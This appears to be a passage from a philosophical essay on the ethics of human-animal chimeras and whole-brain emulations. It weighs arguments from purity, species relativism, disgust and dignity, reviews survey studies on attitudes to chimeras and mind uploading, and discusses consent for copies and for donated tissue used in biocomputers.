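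Chimeras might not cause much confusion. So far even the most mixed ones have been easy to recognise as animals, just as a man with a pig's heart valve is easy to recognise as human. If a chimera could reason and talk, most people would know they shouldn't kill it, even if biologists didn't know how to classify it.

A harder case is a chimpanzee embryo in which human cells replace half of the cells that will form the body. People who think that no embryo matters before it is conscious would not be troubled by it. Those who think that a human embryo has full moral status from conception might not know how to treat it. But they would have no reason to doubt their general view about human beings, because a borderline case does not make the clear cases doubtful.

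Even if people did become confused, the result might be good, according to the encyclopedia's entry. Americans slaughter about 9.5 billion farm animals a year, although most Americans could eat well without meat. If a chimera made them think again about animals, that would probably be moral progress. But this assumes that people would respond to their confusion by thinking better of animals. They might decide that moral status depends on intelligence, and adults with severe cognitive disabilities could then lose some of their protection. That danger deserves more attention than the difficulty of classifying a mouse. Banning chimeras would do little to prevent that loss of protection, though, because philosophers have argued publicly for decades that some humans have no higher status than some animals.

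### What people say when researchers ask them

Researchers can test whether chimeras confuse people. Devolder, Rottman and colleagues (2025) ran three online studies for *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?*, published in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*.

The first study asked 499 American adults about transplanting animal hearts and kidneys into people. On a scale from −3 (very wrong) to 3 (very right), the average answer was 0.85, or mild approval. Participants also rated several claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The claim that the transplant makes the recipient impure averaged 2.34, and the claim that it blurs the distinction between animals and humans averaged 2.94.

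In the second study, 182 British adults compared the moral value of a pig that had human parts with that of an ordinary pig, on a scale where 4 meant "exactly the same" and 7 meant "much more". A pig with a human heart averaged 4.25 and a pig with human brain cells 4.66. Most participants chose 4. They gave a human with pig brain cells the same value as any other human.

In the third study, 330 American adults learned about rats with human brain tissue that researchers did not expect to change the rats' mental abilities. About three-quarters said the rats were 0 per cent human. Participants thought it as permissible to experiment on these rats as on ordinary ones, and disagreed that the implants blur the line between humans and animals (an average rating of 2.01 out of 7). They were noticeably less willing to eat bacon from a pig with human brain tissue, though Devolder and colleagues suspect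 that this may reflect a general dislike of unnatural food.

Devolder and colleagues report no evidence that the public finds chimeras confusing, or ever will. Their results count heavily against the idea that any crossing of the species boundary will cause moral confusion. The results have less bearing on what people would think of an animal that was hard to classify, because nobody in the studies had to judge one, as Devolder and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings also measure how much people valued the animals rather than how sure people were of their judgments. A participant who had no idea what to think might well have chosen the middle of the scale.

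A slightly earlier experiment had less reassuring results. In *The Psychological Process Underlying Attitudes Toward Human-Animal Chimeric Brain Research*, Tanibe, Watanabe and colleagues (2024) asked 896 people, mostly in Britain, to imagine a mouse with human nerve cells related to a mental function such as the sense of pain or self-awareness. Participants rated the permissibility of creating this mouse at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 4.32 for breeding an ordinary mouse for research. They rated using it in research at 3.93, compared with 4.34 for an ordinary mouse.

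These differences are small. People who saw the mouse as more human tended to disapprove more, but people who expected the mouse to have greater abilities did not. Together, the two perceptions explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in approval. When Tanibe and colleagues added four other beliefs, including whether the research was unnatural and whether it would benefit science, all six factors together explained 56 per cent, and seeing the mouse as human no longer made a separate difference. They suggest that people who see the mouse as partly human are more likely to find the research unnatural, and disapprove of it partly for that reason.

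Tanibe and colleagues think their results fit the argument about moral confusion, but they measured disapproval, and a person can disapprove of something without being confused about it. In their pilot study, people who opposed the research wrote that it was "tampering with nature" or that mice should behave like mice. A more natural reading is that a minority of people do object to mixing species, and that this minority doesn't show up in the averages of the three later studies.

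### What bioethicists have made of these arguments

Bioethicists have been much less willing to say that mixing is unnatural. In *Ethical arguments concerning human-animal chimera research*, Kwisda, White and Hübner (2020) searched four databases for articles published up to the end of 2017 and found 88 that gave a moral reason for or against the research. They recorded whether each paper endorsed, rejected or only mentioned each reason. The table shows the number of papers for each of eight reasons against making chimeras.

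| Reason | Mention | Reject | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimeras may blur species identities | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Making them may be unnatural | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Making them may amount to playing God | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| They may violate moral taboos | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| They may provoke instinctive repugnance | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| They may threaten human dignity | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| They may cause moral confusion | 17 | 20 | 4 |
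| People may violate a chimera's human-like rights | 5 | 4 | 12 |

No paper endorses the argument from unnaturalness. Kwisda and colleagues suggest that its critics may be attacking a straw man, or answering arguments from public discussion rather than from journals. The surveys support the second suggestion. Someone can reject the argument and still think that species boundaries matter. Two of the nine papers that reject it endorse the objection from species identity, and one of these is by Robert Streiffer, who later wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on chimeras.

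Kwisda and colleagues warn that these numbers can't show whether an argument is any good. A single sound argument would be enough to show that mixing is wrong, even if every other paper rejected it. The counts also depend on how academic publishing works. Of the 20 papers that reject the argument from moral confusion, 12 are commentaries on Robert and Baylis's 2003 article in the issue that published it, and such commentaries tend to be critical. Baylis herself wrote one of the other eight, a 2008 paper on the use of animal eggs. The 2003 article counts as an endorsement because Kwisda and colleagues count papers that develop a reason of their own as endorsing it. Phillip Karpowicz is the first author of three of the 13 papers that reject the objection from species identity. The review covers only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it leaves out church documents and books.

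The objection in the last row has more endorsements than any other in the review. It concerns how people would treat a chimera with human-like moral status, and someone can accept it without caring about species boundaries. Kwisda and colleagues offer a partial explanation for its support. Few people dispute that such a being should have rights, so critics mostly have to argue that the situation will never arise, and many ethicists don't feel qualified to predict that.

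### What could purity mean for an emulation?

These arguments are about animals and embryos, and extending them to emulations means deciding what an emulation could make impure. Helen's copies have no genes, so they can't affect the human gene pool, the genes that people pass on to their children. Her descendants will be exactly as human as they would have been without the copies. The rat with her neurons doesn't affect the gene pool either, because animals do not pass on their brain cells. Some chimeras might affect it, at least in theory. Robert and Baylis ask what would happen if a mouse with human sperm mated with a mouse with human eggs.

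The objection that it is wrong to mix a human being with a machine hardly applies to copy A, which has no living parts. A man with a pacemaker is more of a mixture, and people don't generally think his surgeon has made him impure. If copying a human mind into a machine is wrong, it is more likely because it degrades the person or takes something from her, which are separate objections.

An emulation that combined two species would be closer to a chimera. Suppose engineers emulate the part of a rat's brain that handles its whiskers and connect it to copy A, which can then feel its way around a simulated room in the dark. If copy A never agreed to this, or finds the new sensations unbearable, the engineers have wronged it. But suppose copy A asked for the whiskers and enjoys them. A defender of species purity would have to say that the mixture is still wrong. That position faces a version of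 the mule problem, because it is hard to see what would be wrong with combining an emulated horse and an emulated donkey.

The argument from moral confusion extends to emulations more easily than the others. If copy A asked a court to stop the clinic from deleting it, the judge might not know whether the case was about killing or about property. The three studies by Devolder and colleagues don't show how people would react to such a request, since they involved pigs with human hearts. But everyone in the courtroom could agree that copy A is not a member of *Homo sapiens* and still disagree about whether it can feel or whether it is Helen, so the confusion would not be about species. It is a good reason to settle the law before anyone makes an emulation, and to wait if no one can settle it in time, but not a reason to think that emulations are wrong in themselves.

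### Are some values only for human beings?

The best secular argument against crossing the boundary is about what people would lose, and it comes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End*. He argues that the value of an experience is relative to a species, so human beings have a strong reason to remain human. He opposes radical enhancement, such as giving people lives that last thousands of years or intellects far beyond any human one, because he thinks it would destroy values that give meaning to human lives. He also opposes uploading, in which a person has her brain scanned in the hope of living on as the emulation. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) points out that Agar had defended a liberal view of eugenics in an earlier book. He is therefore not trying to keep human biology exactly as it is.

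Helen and her husband, for example, may value growing old together, partly because neither of them has much time. A being that expected to live for ten thousand years might not see the point. It might have pleasures that no human being can imagine, but Helen has no more reason to want those than to want the pleasures of a dolphin. The argument gives people a reason to hold on to what they already value. It doesn't assume that mixing species is wrong, so mules are not a counterexample.

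It is less clear why the values should be relative to a species. A monk and a racing driver belong to the same species but would hate to swap lives. If growing old together matters to Helen because she is mortal and loves somebody, it could matter in the same way to a mortal, loving creature from another planet. *Species identity*, a philosophical blog post, describes two hypothetical groups: a selfish, violent future race that has much human DNA and ruins its surroundings, and other beings who look after each other and their planet better than people do. Most people would probably rather leave the world to the second group, although the post notes that such beings are unlikely to share all our values.

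People's values also allow for change. A girl of ten who loves climbing trees may know that she won't care about it at thirty, but that gives her no strong reason to stay ten. Agar could answer that growing up is part of a human life, unlike becoming a thousand times more intelligent. This answer has some force against a sudden and enormous change, since the girl can ask adults what adulthood is like, while Helen would have nobody to ask. It has less force against changes slow enough for people to decide at each stage whether to go on.

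An emulation need not be a radical enhancement. If the scan is accurate, copy A wakes up no cleverer than Helen and just as much in love with her husband. It has lost her body, and perhaps the chance to have children or grow old, though its makers could give it a simulated body that ages. The argument therefore applies most directly to someone who uploads to become much more than human, and much less to someone who only wants to go on as she is.

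The argument is also about what Helen has reason to choose for herself. If she values her human life, she has a reason not to exchange it for life as an emulation. But if the scanner does not harm her, she exchanges nothing, because she remains human. And if she were dying, refusing to upload would not preserve her human life for long. The argument does not imply that copy A's life is bad. If values differ between kinds of being, copy A's life may be good by the standards of its own kind, even if it would not suit Helen.

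Agar's concern would be strongest if nearly everyone uploaded by a method that destroyed the brain. Human beings might then die out, along with everything that only they could value. Anyone who cares about the future of humankind would therefore have a reason to make sure that enough people remained human, which is compatible with making some emulations.

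## Does disgust at such minds show that making them is wrong?

Some people are disgusted by the idea of putting Helen's neurons into a rat but can give no argument against it. They may feel the same about copy A waking up in a computer. If disgust can reveal a wrong that nobody can explain, it matters much less that the arguments about nature and species are weak.

### Kass on repugnance

The best-known defender of this idea is Leon Kass, an American doctor and biochemist who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics. After Dolly the cloned sheep was born, Kass called for a ban on cloning human beings in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression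 of deep wisdom", which reason can't fully put into words.

His examples include incest between father and daughter, even with consent, eating human flesh, mutilating a corpse, rape and murder. He doubts that anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of these acts, but he doesn't think this makes the horror suspect. He is more suspicious of someone who explains why incest is wrong only by citing the genetic risks of inbreeding. That person would have to approve of incest if the couple were infertile.

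Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a wrong, and that those who would dismiss it bear the burden of argument. In a 2013 interview excerpted on the website Contemporary Thinkers, he compared repugnance in the soul to pain in the body. The comparison is a good one, but it only partly supports his conclusion, because pain is a reason to see a doctor, who sometimes finds no injury. *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, defends moral sentiments that people can't articulate, but concedes that they are not always reliable.

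Kass also argues that a cloned child would have a genotype that had already lived, that cloning would turn having children into manufacture, and that it would give the makers too much power over the child. These reasons were written about cloning and need extending to emulations, where the first becomes stronger. Kass points out that a clone starts life as a baby. Copy A starts with Helen's whole past, so it has more cause than a clone to feel that somebody has already lived its life. But a person can weigh that worry without feeling any disgust. The disputed claim is that disgust counts as evidence even when nobody can find a reason behind it.

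### Douglas on dirt

The same hair is clean on someone's head and dirty in her soup. Mary Douglas explained both impurity and taboo as violations of people's categories, and made famous the old saying that dirt is matter out of place. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she argued that people use ideas about pollution both to influence each other's behaviour, as when parents tell a child that a forbidden act is filthy, and to express a shared order that gives meaning to their experience.

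An emulation is likely to seem impure in this sense. People sort the world into persons and machines, and copy A talks like a person but runs on a machine, so disgust at it would be unsurprising even if making it wronged nobody. Douglas's account doesn't show that the disgust is mistaken, though, because some classifications are worth defending, as most people would say of the one that separates human beings from food.

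Things that fit no category do not always disgust people. According to the British Academy, Douglas suggested that the Lele, a people of central Africa, held the pangolin sacred partly because it defied classification. The pangolin is a scaly mammal that curls up in front of hunters instead of running away. People might come to feel the same way about emulations.

### What people think of mind uploading

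In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), the psychologists Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues tested who objects to emulation. Across a pilot and three further studies, 952 people read a story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. At the end his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his decision on a seven-point scale, judging, for example, whether it was immoral or whether he deserved punishment.

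In the purity questionnaire, people rated how strongly they agreed that chastity is an important virtue, and how much standards of purity and decency matter to right and wrong. On the sexual disgust scale, they rated how disgusting they would find things like hearing two strangers have sex. Neither measure mentioned minds or computers. The table shows how much disapproval rose with each extra point on these scales, after the researchers controlled for the other factors in their model. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

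| Participants | Rise per point of purity | Rise per point of sexual disgust | Variation explained by the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online (pilot) | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | not reported | 20% |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.49) | not reported | 31% |
| 221 visitors to the same library | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | 32% |
| 303 Finnish students online | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.28) | 9% |

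Each extra point on the purity scale went with 0.27 points more condemnation of the scientist, so someone at the top of the scale would condemn the scientist about 1.6 points more than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. This noticeable difference appeared in two countries, though it was about half as large among the students. Most of the variation in people's judgments remained unexplained. Science fiction fans approved more in all four studies. Sensitivity to germs and disease made no clear difference, so people who condemned the scientist don't seem to have been thinking of the machines as an infection.

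Laakasuo and colleagues randomly varied three details of the story. In the first library study, the scientist uploaded his mind to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. In the second, his heart either stopped or kept beating, and the story either described how he felt afterwards or didn't. None of these changes had a detectable effect. Putting a human mind in a chimpanzee's body, unlike putting it in a computer, crosses the species boundary, so it should have bothered people more if that boundary were what mattered most to them. But with about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

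The researchers measured participants' concern for purity and their sexual disgust, but did not vary either to see whether judgments changed. Disgust may therefore lead people to condemn uploading, or something else, such as a religious upbringing, may cause both. The researchers controlled for religiosity in the pilot, and purity still predicted disapproval, but other factors could explain the link. In both library studies, concern about preventing harm predicted disapproval about as strongly as purity did. Laakasuo and colleagues think the harm result was probably a false positive, since it didn't appear among the Americans or the students.

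Another of their results is hard to interpret. They report that people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, and infer that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide. But they also write that higher scores on their suicide scale mean greater acceptance of suicide, and the questions they list fit that description. If that description is right, people who accepted suicide were more likely to approve of uploading. Either way, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's moral values.

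Laakasuo and colleagues connect their findings with Kass, who condemned technologies for transforming human beings largely because they disgusted him. But Kass's argument relies on widespread revulsion, and the participants in their studies were not very revolted. When asked how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, they gave average ratings of 2.9 out of 7 in the pilot and 2.7 in the second library study.

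Kass might reply that films and jokes have dulled people's disgust, as he said they had with cloning. The results for science fiction fans fit that reply, but they could also arise because people stop being disgusted once an idea is familiar, or because people who already like the idea of uploading read more science fiction. And if, on his reply, disgust is evidence of a wrong but its absence only shows that people have become insensitive, then no survey could count against Kass, and so none could support him either.

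### Who approves of it?

In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave nearly the same story to 1,007 English speakers online. People more prone to sexual disgust were again less likely to approve of uploading (a correlation of −0.32), and the link remained after the researchers allowed for political conservatism. People who thought it more acceptable to kill one person to save several were more likely to approve (a correlation of 0.26).

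People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, also tended to approve more of the upload. The correlation was only 0.18, which by itself would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in approval. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that psychopathy would be the trait that mattered. They switched to Machiavellianism after finding that link to be weak, so the result needs a fresh test. They take it as support for the fear that callous people will be especially keen to upload themselves and gain power over others. But the participants only judged a scientist in a story. They didn't say that they wanted to upload themselves, or what they would do with a digital mind if they had one.

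*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) relates approval to people's beliefs about death. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.58 among those who thought the soul or conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were uncertain, and 3.91, still near the midpoint, among those who believed it survives. People who felt more strongly that their own lives mattered in the universe also approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife. The analysis was exploratory and used the same 1,007 people as the 2021 study, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. It does suggest a reason for objecting that has little to do with contamination. Someone who believes that her soul will survive death may think the scientist has given up a soul for a mere copy.

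Laakasuo told Dolan (2021, *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*) that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but could not explain it. One suggestion in the 2018 paper is that both reactions come from a dislike of treating people as objects. If that is right, some of what looks like squeamishness is a moral concern that people could state and defend.

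People who value purity tend to condemn uploading somewhat more than others do, but they may not all be thinking about purity when they condemn it. Someone with a high or low purity score may object because they think the scientist has killed himself. The studies also don't refute the purity objection. If it were worthless because easily disgusted people tend to hold it, then approval of uploading would also be worthless, since manipulative people tend to approve.

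The studies also leave out much of what matters about copies. In the story, the scientist's body collapses, so there is never more than one of him, whereas Helen goes home while her copies are running. The questions were about his decision to upload himself, not about how anyone should treat the mind in the computer. A person could condemn his decision and still think deleting him would be murder.

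### Disgust at interracial marriage

The usual argument against Kass is historical. Many white people once found interracial marriage disgusting and claimed to know, just by looking at a couple, that it was wrong. They were as sure as Kass is that cloning is wrong. If disgust misled them, perhaps nobody should rely on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can misuse a kind of argument in one area and use it properly in another. Men once justified controlling women by saying it was for the women's own good. That was unjust, but it is still right to stop a toddler, for his own good, from running into the road. So one terrible mistake doesn't prove that disgust is always mistaken. Sympathy also misleads people, as when they spend a fortune on one appealing child and ignore a thousand others, but nobody concludes that they should stop feeling it.

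Paternalism suits a toddler and not a woman because the toddler doesn't understand traffic and the woman does. Kass would need a similar difference to separate disgust at cloning from disgust at interracial marriage. He can't find it in how the disgust feels, since both kinds feel like knowledge. The obvious place to look is in what the acts do to people. Marriage between a black woman and a white man who love each other wrongs nobody, whereas a father who sleeps with his daughter abuses his power over her, which also makes her consent doubtful. But once we use those facts to decide which disgust to trust, we already know which act is wrong, and the disgust adds little.

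Laakasuo and colleagues note that people who are particularly averse to germs tend to avoid people with unusual bodies. Disgust helps people avoid disease, but it can thus also turn them against harmless people. A chimera or an emulation would be stranger than any human being, so disgust is especially likely to mislead people about such minds.

Disgust can still be useful. If a visitor feels sick on learning that a company deletes ten thousand copies of a woman's mind every night, the feeling may draw his attention to something he would otherwise have taken for routine computer maintenance. He can then work out what is wrong, which is that the copies may be people and the company may be killing them.

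### Killing one patient to save five

Kass has a better defence, which is that everybody relies on some moral judgments without having a theory to support them. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting his organs into them. Nearly everyone knows that this would be wrong. Yet many of the same people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and philosophers still disagree, after decades of work, about how to distinguish the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people can condemn the surgeon without first having a satisfactory theory. A defender of species purity can ask why she needs one to condemn Helen's rat.

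She can also appeal to moral particularists, who think a feature can count against an act in one setting but not in another, without any general rule that determines when. If they are right, it is unfair to demand a principle that distinguishes the rat from the mule.

But the surgeon's critics can give reasons, even though they lack a theory. The healthy patient would lose his life. He hasn't agreed to die, he has a right not to be killed, and he came to the hospital trusting the surgeon to look after him. Philosophers disagree about why these reasons outweigh saving five lives here when similar reasons seem not to in the trolley case. No comparable reasons apply to Helen's rat, because Helen has agreed, the rat is comfortable, and nobody has lost anything. Kass's own strongest examples are like the surgeon case. Even if no argument is equal to the horror of murder, anyone can say what murder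 does to the victim.

The defender could answer that she does have a reason, that the rat mixes two species, and that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. If someone asked why it matters that the patient would die, his friends might not know what to say either. This is a fair point, and it means nobody can prove her wrong. But people on all sides of the argument about chimeras agree that a man's death matters, and they disagree about whether mixing species does. Her disgust may explain why she believes mixing matters, but it gives someone who doesn't feel it no reason to agree. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that people who don't share the reaction may reject the argument without being careless about the evidence.

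Reasons also explain when a judgment should change. If the healthy patient had already died of a stroke and had agreed to donate his organs, the surgeon could use them to save all five, because the facts that made killing him wrong would no longer hold. Someone disgusted by Helen's rat can question her reaction in the same way. If she feels better when she learns that the rat is not in pain, she was probably worried about suffering. If it helps to learn that the rat still thinks like a rat, she may have been afraid that something like a person was trapped inside it. Both worries are good reasons to object to some chimeras, and neither depends on species purity. If her disgust stays the same whatever she learns, she may still be right, but she has found nothing that could persuade anybody else.

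## Is copying a human mind degrading, and to whom?

Someone who objects to copying Helen may call it degrading rather than disgusting. That complaint is easier to examine, because to degrade somebody is to treat them as lower than they are, and we can ask whether copying does this to the mind that the clinic makes, to Helen herself, or to humankind. Most writers who make the complaint appeal to human dignity, and most have chimeras or clones in mind, so their arguments need extending before they apply to an emulation.

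### Capacities trapped in the wrong body

Phillip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy defended a good deal of research that puts human stem cells into animal embryos. But in papers of 2004 and 2005 they opposed making any chimera that might develop something like a human mind. Palacios-González (2015), in *Human dignity and the creation of human–nonhuman chimeras*, examined five arguments they gave for this. In one of them, the animal receives part of what a human mind needs, but in a body that can't use it:

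1. People have dignity because of a family of capacities, such as reasoning, choosing freely, using language, sympathising with others and taking part in social life.
2. Torturers and slave owners violate dignity by stopping people from using these capacities.
3. It is even worse to diminish or destroy the capacities themselves.
4. A scientist who gives an animal the physical basis of these capacities, in a body where they work badly or not at all, diminishes or destroys them.
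5. So the scientist violates human dignity, and does something worse than the torturer does.

Their most extreme example is a monkey or ape with an entire human brain. A more realistic one is a clump of human stem cells placed in an animal embryo a few days old.

Palacios-González rejects the fourth step because the embryo has none of these capacities before the scientist alters it, so the scientist can't diminish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a dilemma. Either the human cells give the animal the capacities, in which case it has gained them, or they don't, in which case it had none to lose.

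Another objection in the encyclopedia's entry is that too many things count as the physical basis of a capacity. A vet who stitches a mouse's wound restores its blood pressure, which any animal needs in order to reason, but the mouse still can't reason afterwards and the vet has degraded nobody. Karpowicz and his co-authors also write more narrowly of components closely connected with the capacities. But if those components are enough to produce the capacities, the animal gains those capacities, as before. Palacios-González adds the case of a patient who has lost her higher capacities through illness. If a doctor restores a little of them with a graft, she ends up with capacities that barely work, and it would be absurd to accuse the doctor of degrading her.

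The dilemma works less well against the extreme example, because a whole human brain has to come from somebody. If a man wakes up in the body of a monkey that can't talk, he has lost his ability to talk. That would be a terrible injury, but the victim is a human being who already existed. The example therefore gives no reason to object to neurons grown from Helen's skin, because growing them takes no mental ability away from anyone.

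Karpowicz and his co-authors also argue that the laboratory would make the chimera to use in place of a human in experiments that would be unethical on humans. Palacios-González replies that nothing forces the laboratory to treat it that way. He points out that slaves don't violate dignity by having children, even though somebody will use those children merely as a means. The comparison is imperfect, because the parents don't enslave their own child, whereas the laboratory both makes the chimera and plans to experiment on it. A slave owner who breeds slaves for sale is a closer match, and his wrongdoing starts before any child is born. So it is wrong to make a chimera with a humanlike mind for harmful research. This objection doesn't apply to makers who are willing and able to treat the chimera as its moral status requires.

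Researchers might say that such a chimera still lives better than an ordinary laboratory monkey. The encyclopedia's entry compares this to the case of an employer who pays less than justice requires. The worker may be better off with the job than without it, but that doesn't excuse the wage, because she is entitled to more.

Palacios-González also defends the makers by arguing that they can't harm a being by creating it unless its life is not worth living, because without them it would never have existed. That may be true of a chimera that starts as a mixed embryo, but not of the rats that received human organoids soon after birth. Those rats were already alive, so the researchers could have made their lives better or worse.

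### An emulation with no body

An emulation fits the argument about trapped capacities better than a chimera does. Helen's capacities developed over decades in a human body and among other people, and an accurate scan would copy them in working order. Suppose the clinic runs copy A without a simulated body or any connection to the outside world. Copy A can reason, remember its wedding and decide what to say to Helen's husband, but has no way to say it.

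A brain that grew in a monkey's skull might never have learned a language, so there might be nobody inside with anything to say. But copy A could talk to anyone who gave it a voice, so the clinic can't reply that the capacities never existed.

The clinic has stopped copy A, a person, from using capacities she has, which is what Karpowicz and his co-authors said about the torturer and the slave owner. This would be a serious wrong even if she felt quite calm. The clinic can still say that it destroyed no capacities, since Helen has all of hers and copy A has had her own from the start, but that doesn't answer the charge of preventing their use.

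The clinic could fix this by giving copy A a voice and a body to control. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who are fully conscious but can move only their eyes. Keeping such a patient alive doesn't degrade her, but leaving her for years without trying to find a way for her to communicate might. So the strongest example of trapped capacities is a reason not to run an emulation in isolation, or not to run it at all if nobody could build it a body or a voice.

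Engineers could also actually destroy a capacity that a mind already has. If they cut out copy A's ability to use language after it had been running for a week, they could not use the dilemma as a defense. The same would be true if experimenters took away the speech of a chimera that had learned to talk. Both acts wrong a mind that already exists, and they would be just as wrong if the victim were an ordinary human being.

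### What would Helen be agreeing to?

Suppose Helen agreed to the scan to have a backup in case of illness. Her employer buys the file from the clinic, runs it, and asks the copy whether Helen is planning to leave. If the copy won't say, the employer keeps resetting it and trying friendlier approaches until it answers. An insurer could rehearse its sales pitch on the copy a thousand times, then use the best version on Helen.

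Helen has lost control over who knows her thoughts, even though nobody has touched her or looked at her diary. Other people can usually learn what she is thinking only if she tells them or lets it show. The copy lets them find out without her, until its thinking gradually drifts too far from hers. The copy can object to the interrogation and the resets, and Helen can object that her employer is using her own thoughts against her.

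Helen's consent therefore has to cover more than the scan. *Replication Ethics* (2017) starts from the assumption that if people can cheaply emulate someone once, they can easily do it many times. Helen may agree to one copy but be horrified by a thousand. She needs to know who may run the file, how often and for what purpose, and what will stop a buyer from ignoring those limits.

It is harder to say whether Helen could withdraw her consent. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper about digital duplicates of Holocaust survivors who gave testimony, asks whether people can withdraw consent to a duplicate after giving it. With a chatbot they could, since its makers could delete it without killing anyone. Helen could also tell the clinic to erase her file before anyone ran it. But once copy A is awake, erasing it would kill someone. Helen could still forbid further copies, but with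 A she would be like a parent who regrets having a child.

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* also asks whether making a duplicate, like becoming a slave, might be something nobody can truly consent to. The comparison doesn't work for Helen's scan, because she goes home with all her rights, whereas a slave gives up control of her own future. But Helen can't sign away copy A's freedom, just as she couldn't with the contract for ten years of unpaid work.

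### Copying the dead

Ruth died before anyone scanned her, so the clinic can't ask whether she wanted to be copied. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) proposes that a chatbot imitating a dead person should be based on what that person intended while alive, and should use only data they provided for it. If that rule is sensible for Ruth's letters, it is at least as sensible for her brain, which also contains things she chose not to write down.

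People care about many things they will never experience, which counts against the objection that the dead have no interests and so cannot be wronged. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a parent who dies before finishing a letter of advice for a child's eighteenth birthday. A duplicate might be able to finish it, and that could fulfil the parent's wish even though the parent would never know. If it makes sense to fulfil Ruth's wishes after her death, it also makes sense to say that someone has gone against them. A reader who doubts this can still accept that people should keep promises to the dying, because the living rely on others to do the same for them.

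Suppose Ruth left no instructions. Doctors who find an unconscious patient bleeding to death assume she would want treatment. If an emulation would be a way for Ruth to survive, the clinic could argue that her case is similar. If it would be a new person with her memories, scanning her is more like taking a tissue sample from a stranger who can't object. So the right default depends partly on whether a copy is the same person as the original, and philosophers disagree about that. But Ruth's brain is preserved, so the clinic has more time than the doctors and less excuse for guessing.

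*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* raises the question of whether relatives may consent on behalf of the dead. Ruth's daughter probably knows better than anyone what her mother would have said about being scanned. But she may want her mother back so badly that she would agree to almost anything. It would be sensible to ask her what Ruth wanted, and to decide on that evidence rather than on the daughter's own wishes.

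### Donors whose cells run computers

People have already lost control over what happens to their cells. In July 2026, researchers warned in *Nature* that people who donate tissue to medical research may not know that it could end up in a biocomputer, a device that uses brain organoids to process information. Engineers are interested in neurons because they store and process information in the same material and use very little energy. According to Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026), organoids have already done simple computing tasks. JMIR reports that two companies, Cortical Labs and FinalSpark, make biocomputers and are working with bioethicists.

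Many tissue banks ask for broad consent, which lets scientists use a sample in studies that nobody has planned yet. A donor who agrees in order to help cancer patients may never imagine that a company will sell computing time on her neurons. The *Nature* article compares this with the case of the Havasupai, a Native American people. In the 1990s, members gave blood for research on diabetes. Years later they discovered that scientists had also used it to study their ancestry and mental illness, and the dispute went to court.

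Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports a recommendation in *Nature* that researchers should preferably make new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If they can't, they should ask earlier donors for consent again. An independent committee should decide about existing samples only when neither is possible, for example because nobody can trace the donor. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, law professor Henry Greely similarly calls for "something more than just a blanket consent" for controversial research in general.

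The evidence about what donors want is mixed. Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, in *Human brain organoids and stakeholders’ attitudes*, reviewed 13 studies in 2026. In a Japanese survey of 326 people, 36 per cent rejected broad consent for making brain organoids, and 37 per cent said it depended on the circumstances. Among 67 American donors and parents of donors, most accepted broad consent for health research, but the complaint in *Nature* is that biocomputing isn't health research. Other participants worried about companies making excessive profits. Most of the studies are small, and they asked about organoids in general, so nobody yet knows how many donors would object to a biocomputer.

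Inarimori and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Donors could approve a set of rules and the people who enforce them instead of each study, or they could receive regular updates and change their choices over time. Updates would give donors more control, but some donors would find them a burden, and others have no reliable internet access. Inarimori and colleagues suggest combining approval of the rules with short explanations at important moments. A new use as different as biocomputing seems important enough to explain to donors.

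This complaint differs from Helen's. The organoid carries none of the donor's memories, so nobody can question it about her. The Havasupai had a good complaint about the use of their blood, even though blood cannot think. In both cases, scientists took what people gave for one purpose and used it for another.

### Would a duplicate make Helen less valuable?

Copying Helen might degrade her even if she consents. Many people think a person is precious partly because there is only one of her. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked whether duplicates make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. They were writing about digital duplicates such as chatbots, not emulations.

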